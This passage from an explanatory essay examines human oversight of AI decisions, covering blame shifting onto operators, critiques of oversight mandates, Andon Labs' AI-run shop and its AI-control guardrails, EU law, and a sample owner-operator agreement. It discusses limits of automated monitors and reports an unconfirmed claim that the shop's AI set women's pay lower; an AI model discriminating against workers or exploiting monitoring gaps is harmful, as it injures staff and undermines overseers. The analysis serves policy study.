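Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they raised the nose until the plane stalled. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. Elish explains that under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the plane still crashes after that, only the pilot can be judged to have failed.

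A confirmed instruction could have the same effect in a plant room. The line "wrong if the soil feels wet" is meant to help the operator catch a mistake. After a loss, the owner could treat it as proof that the operator, not the AI, was at fault.

Elish thinks some automated systems have no moral crumple zone. In the mid-1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The machine's operators had no way to see the fault, and the public heard about it nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already pointed to the manufacturer. She therefore expects misplaced blame mostly in the period right after a well-publicised accident. Her evidence comes from news coverage and official reports, and she doesn't address legal liability.

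The two accidents were chosen because they fit her idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is. An experiment by Awad and colleagues, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), gives her idea some independent support. Participants read about crashes in which a driver and an automated car shared control, and they blamed the driver more when both had made a mistake.

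The Tempe crash is a less clear example. The local police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly at fault because she had been watching television instead of the road, but she may still have received more than her share of the blame.

### Can a required human check make things worse?

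Green (2021) argues that laws can create this problem on purpose or by accident. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies that require a person to oversee a government algorithm. He concluded that people mostly can't do this oversight. Requiring it anyway makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable, lets the agency and the seller avoid responsibility, and shifts the blame to front-line staff.

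His point about acceptability is that a weak check can lead to more mistakes if the owner adopts an AI because of it. Suppose a person deciding alone makes 12 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. An AI makes 20, and a reviewer catches four of them, leaving 16. The reviewer has improved on the AI's results, but if the owner adopted the AI only because a reviewer would check its decisions, mistakes have risen from 12 to 16.

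Green concedes that oversight can improve. Experience helped the radiologists resist wrong suggestions, and the café staff in Stockholm caught the mistake with the eggs. FedScoop proposes naming an official who can override or suspend the system and who accepts responsibility for it. That would help a reviewer who sees an error and has no power to act on it, but not one who has stopped looking for errors.

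Green proposes moving the main check from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the case and approve or reject it. This could also fail, since officials can approve a poor justification as carelessly as an operator approves a watering amount. But it puts the decision, and some of the blame, with the people who choose the system.

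An owner can copy the procedure on a small scale in a plant room. The owner writes half a page on why the AI should make a given decision, adds the results of the seeded-fault tests, and shows it to the operator before the work starts. If the operator says "I can't see the roots, so I won't catch that", they have found a flaw that working more carefully would not fix.

### Andon Labs and the case against human decision-makers

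Andon Labs shares Green's doubts but draws a different conclusion. Its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, states that "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage". The company wants to rely instead on *AI control*, research into monitoring and restricting AI systems so that they can't do serious harm even if they behave badly. It tests this approach by running real businesses without human "decision-makers", as Petersson calls them.

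The workers still have a human employer. According to blooloop, Andon Labs says that it employs all the shop's staff itself, pays them a fair, guaranteed wage and gives them full legal protection. The company also says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone, and Lichtenberg notes that it added the words "For now". Stan (2026) concludes in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the employment structure is what protects the workers. That seems right, because if Luna ran out of money, the staff could still claim their wages from Andon Labs, which is a legal entity.

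Andon Labs' staff also hold more power over Luna than the slogan suggests. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes a guardrail system that compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the staff, who can then intervene. Petersson said they would step in if Luna did something illegal or unethical. They considered the dismissal of the worker who was often late and let it stand because they thought it was warranted. In practice they approved it, so Luna's judgement was not the only one involved.

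A colleague of the dismissed worker was not upset, though he is only one worker and he kept his job. Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026) quotes him calling the job the easiest he had ever had and his manager "a damn near non-entity". Luna had also recommended that the news of the dismissal come in a conversation, so a person had to deliver it.

The public accounts differ on which model made the recommendation. Stan names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the company's post, reproduced in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, names Claude Opus 4.8. The company is more likely to know. Anyone who wants to contest a dismissal needs to know which model recommended it, since another model might have judged the same record differently. However, Andon Labs replayed the case on seven models and said that most would have done the same.

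The business magazine Success makes a more serious claim, that Luna set women's pay $2 an hour lower than a man's. No other account seems to confirm it, and with so few staff, the gap could have reflected experience or negotiation. If the gap was discrimination, Andon Labs would have to answer for it as the employer.

### Where the disagreement lies

People on the other side want a person to keep the final decision wherever an AI could hurt someone. Mitchell, Ghosh and two others argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people grow as people hand over more control. Mitchell and Ghosh plainly don't believe human checks are always good, since they later warned with a colleague that "oversight degrades the overseer", but they think a tired person who can intervene is safer than nobody.

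Both sides therefore know that human checks are often poor, but they disagree about what to do next. Andon Labs would put its effort into automatic monitoring. But a guardrail that compares an AI's behaviour with its instructions can't detect a bad instruction or a mistake that breaks no rule. Luna was patient with the late worker for months, which apparently broke no rule that the guardrail enforced, so people had to notice the problem themselves.

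This matters more when a mistake can't be undone. A shop can put a thousand unwanted toilet-seat covers on sale, and a wrongly dismissed worker can at least get back pay, but nobody can undo a burn or a chemical injury. Most of the published mistakes at the Andon Labs businesses resulted in lost money or time, so we can learn little from them about how its approach would work where an error could injure somebody. The final-decision rule is strongest in those cases, but it isn't sufficient. An approver who catches one dangerous instruction in five still lets four through, so the heater needs its cut-out no matter who makes the final decision.

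They also differ over what it takes to hold somebody to account. An AI has no wages or licence to lose. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a legal commentary on RentAHuman, points out that no legal system grants personhood to an AI that hires people. Supporters of a final human decision often treat this as a reason to have a person approve each action. But whoever answers for the result need not be the person who approved the action. Andon Labs can be liable as an employer for a decision none of its staff made, while an operator who approves everything may be blamed without having the money to compensate anyone.

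In a plant room, it seems best to let the AI decide where mistakes would be minor and reversible, leave the decision to a person where somebody could get hurt, and hold the owner responsible for both kinds of decision.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

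Article 26 leaves the choice of this person to the organisation that uses the system, and the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with the lower figure as the maximum for small companies. McClune (2026) is therefore partly unfair to complain, in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, that nobody says who this person is or how to enforce the rule. But the Act sets no minimum share of errors that the person must catch, so a company could appoint a trained person with full authority who misses 16 errors in 20.

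These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's third annex, including employment. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028.

The list doesn't include watering herbs or asking the only operator to water them. The employment entry covers AI systems that recruit people, decide on their terms of work, promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate their performance. A project could start doing this without anyone noticing. If the software records how fast an operator answers and how many seeded faults they catch, and the AI then rates the operator, the project has probably become high-risk. It is less likely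 to be high-risk, and is fairer to the operator, if the owner keeps those results and a person interprets them.

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further in the few places where it applies. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. A platform must have people regularly evaluate the effects of its automated decisions, and must protect them from dismissal or discipline for doing so, including when they override a decision. Only a human may decide to suspend or end a worker's account or contract. Workers can ask for an explanation of certain decisions and request a review, and the platform then has two weeks to reply. The platform also mustn't use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health.

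To count as a digital labour platform, a business must provide a service at least partly online and at a customer's request. Paid work by individuals must be an essential part of the service, and the business must use automated systems to monitor or direct that work. A shop that employs two assistants to sell candles would normally fall outside this definition. RentAHuman might fall within it for work done in the EU, unless it only puts customers and workers in touch.

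The right to get away from danger is older and reaches much smaller workplaces. Under the EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work, an employer may not penalise workers who leave an area because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. The Employment Rights Act 1996 gives similar protection in Great Britain. The US rule is narrower. It protects a refusal only if the employee acts in good faith, a reasonable person would agree that there is a real danger of death or serious injury, there is no time to get an inspection and, where possible, the employee has first asked the employer to fix the problem. Sweden also lets workers' safety representatives halt dangerous work until the authorities decide.

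If each project were in the EU, the rules would probably reach them as follows:

| Project | AI Act oversight duties, from December 2027 | Platform Work Directive | Protection for leaving dangerous work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's hobby laboratory | No | No | Not needed, because nobody gives the person orders |
| Small laboratory with an employed operator | Only if the AI evaluates or manages the operator in a listed way | No | Yes |
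| Shop whose AI hires and assesses staff | Probably | Normally no | Yes |
| Website where AI agents hire people for single tasks | Possibly | Possibly | Depends on whether the worker counts as an employee |

Of the projects with paid staff described so far, only the Stockholm café is in the EU. Petersson told *Fortune* that it had passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. The authorities evidently applied ordinary labour law to a café with an AI manager without waiting for the AI Act.

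In many countries, these laws protect an operator who refuses to mop around a live plug. They do little for an operator who refuses to water the basil when it is already waterlogged. That operator is disobeying an instruction, unless the owner has agreed otherwise.

### A one-page agreement

For decades, factories have let workers stop production. At Toyota, a worker who sees a fault can pull a cord that lights a signal board called an andon. A team leader comes to help, and the line stops if they can't fix the problem in time, so most faults get attention without halting the factory. In the plant room, a refusal can likewise draw attention to a problem with one pot while other work continues, leaving the stop for problems that affect the whole room.

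Allowing stops can save the owner money even if most are needless. With the printed page and a deputy in place, a stop costs about £10, and the plants at risk are worth £400. If only one stop in 20 prevents such a loss, the owner spends £200 to save £400. But if a needless stop costs the operator an hour's pay, £24, and a justified one earns them nothing, they have a good reason never to press the switch. The agreement therefore has to protect the operator when a stop turns out to be unnecessary.

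Nobody appears to have tested an agreement like this one. It can't reduce anyone's legal rights, and a project with employees also needs a proper contract.

> **Agreement between the owner and the operator**
>
> **1. People.** The owner is ______. The operator is ______. The deputy is ______. The AI is equipment that the owner provides. It is nobody's employer.
>
> **2. Deciding.** The AI may set watering amounts and the target temperature within the limits on the attached sheet. The owner decides about purchases, throwing plants away, and the operator's pay, hours and job.
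>
> **3. Refusing.** The operator may refuse any instruction that seems dangerous, wrong or unclear. They tell the owner what they saw, but don't have to prove that they are right.
>
> **4. Stopping.** Anyone in the room may press the red switch by the door, which cuts off the AI and leaves the equipment in its safe state. They need no permission. If there is smoke or any other danger to people, they leave first.
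>
> **5. No penalty.** The owner will not reduce pay or hours, discipline the operator or end the work because of an honest refusal or stop, even an unnecessary one. The owner pays for the time it takes.
>
> **6. Restarting.** Only the owner or the deputy may restart the AI, after hearing from the person who stopped it.
>
> **7. Changing the rules.** The AI and the operator may propose changes. Only the owner may make them, in writing, after asking the operator. The owner answers the operator's proposals within seven days.
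>
> **8. Time and training.** The owner pays by the hour, allows at least ___ minutes a visit for checking, and trains the operator to recognise the faults on the attached sheet.
>
> **9. Records.** The operator may see everything the project records about them. The owner uses response times and test results to improve the work, and never to set pay or impose discipline. The AI does not rate the operator.
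>
> **10. Answering for the result.** The owner answers for the AI, the equipment and any loss that follows from carrying out an instruction in good faith. A warning in an instruction does not move that responsibility to the operator. The operator answers for honest reports and for deliberate damage.
>
> **11. After an accident.** The owner keeps all logs unaltered, including the name of the AI model. Both people write down what they saw before discussing the cause. The owner also writes down who chose the limits, the staffing and the equipment.
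>
> **12. Practice and review.** The operator presses the red switch as a test every three months. Both people review this page every six months, and whenever the model, the operator or the equipment changes.
>
> Signed: ____________ (owner)  ____________ (operator)  Date: ________
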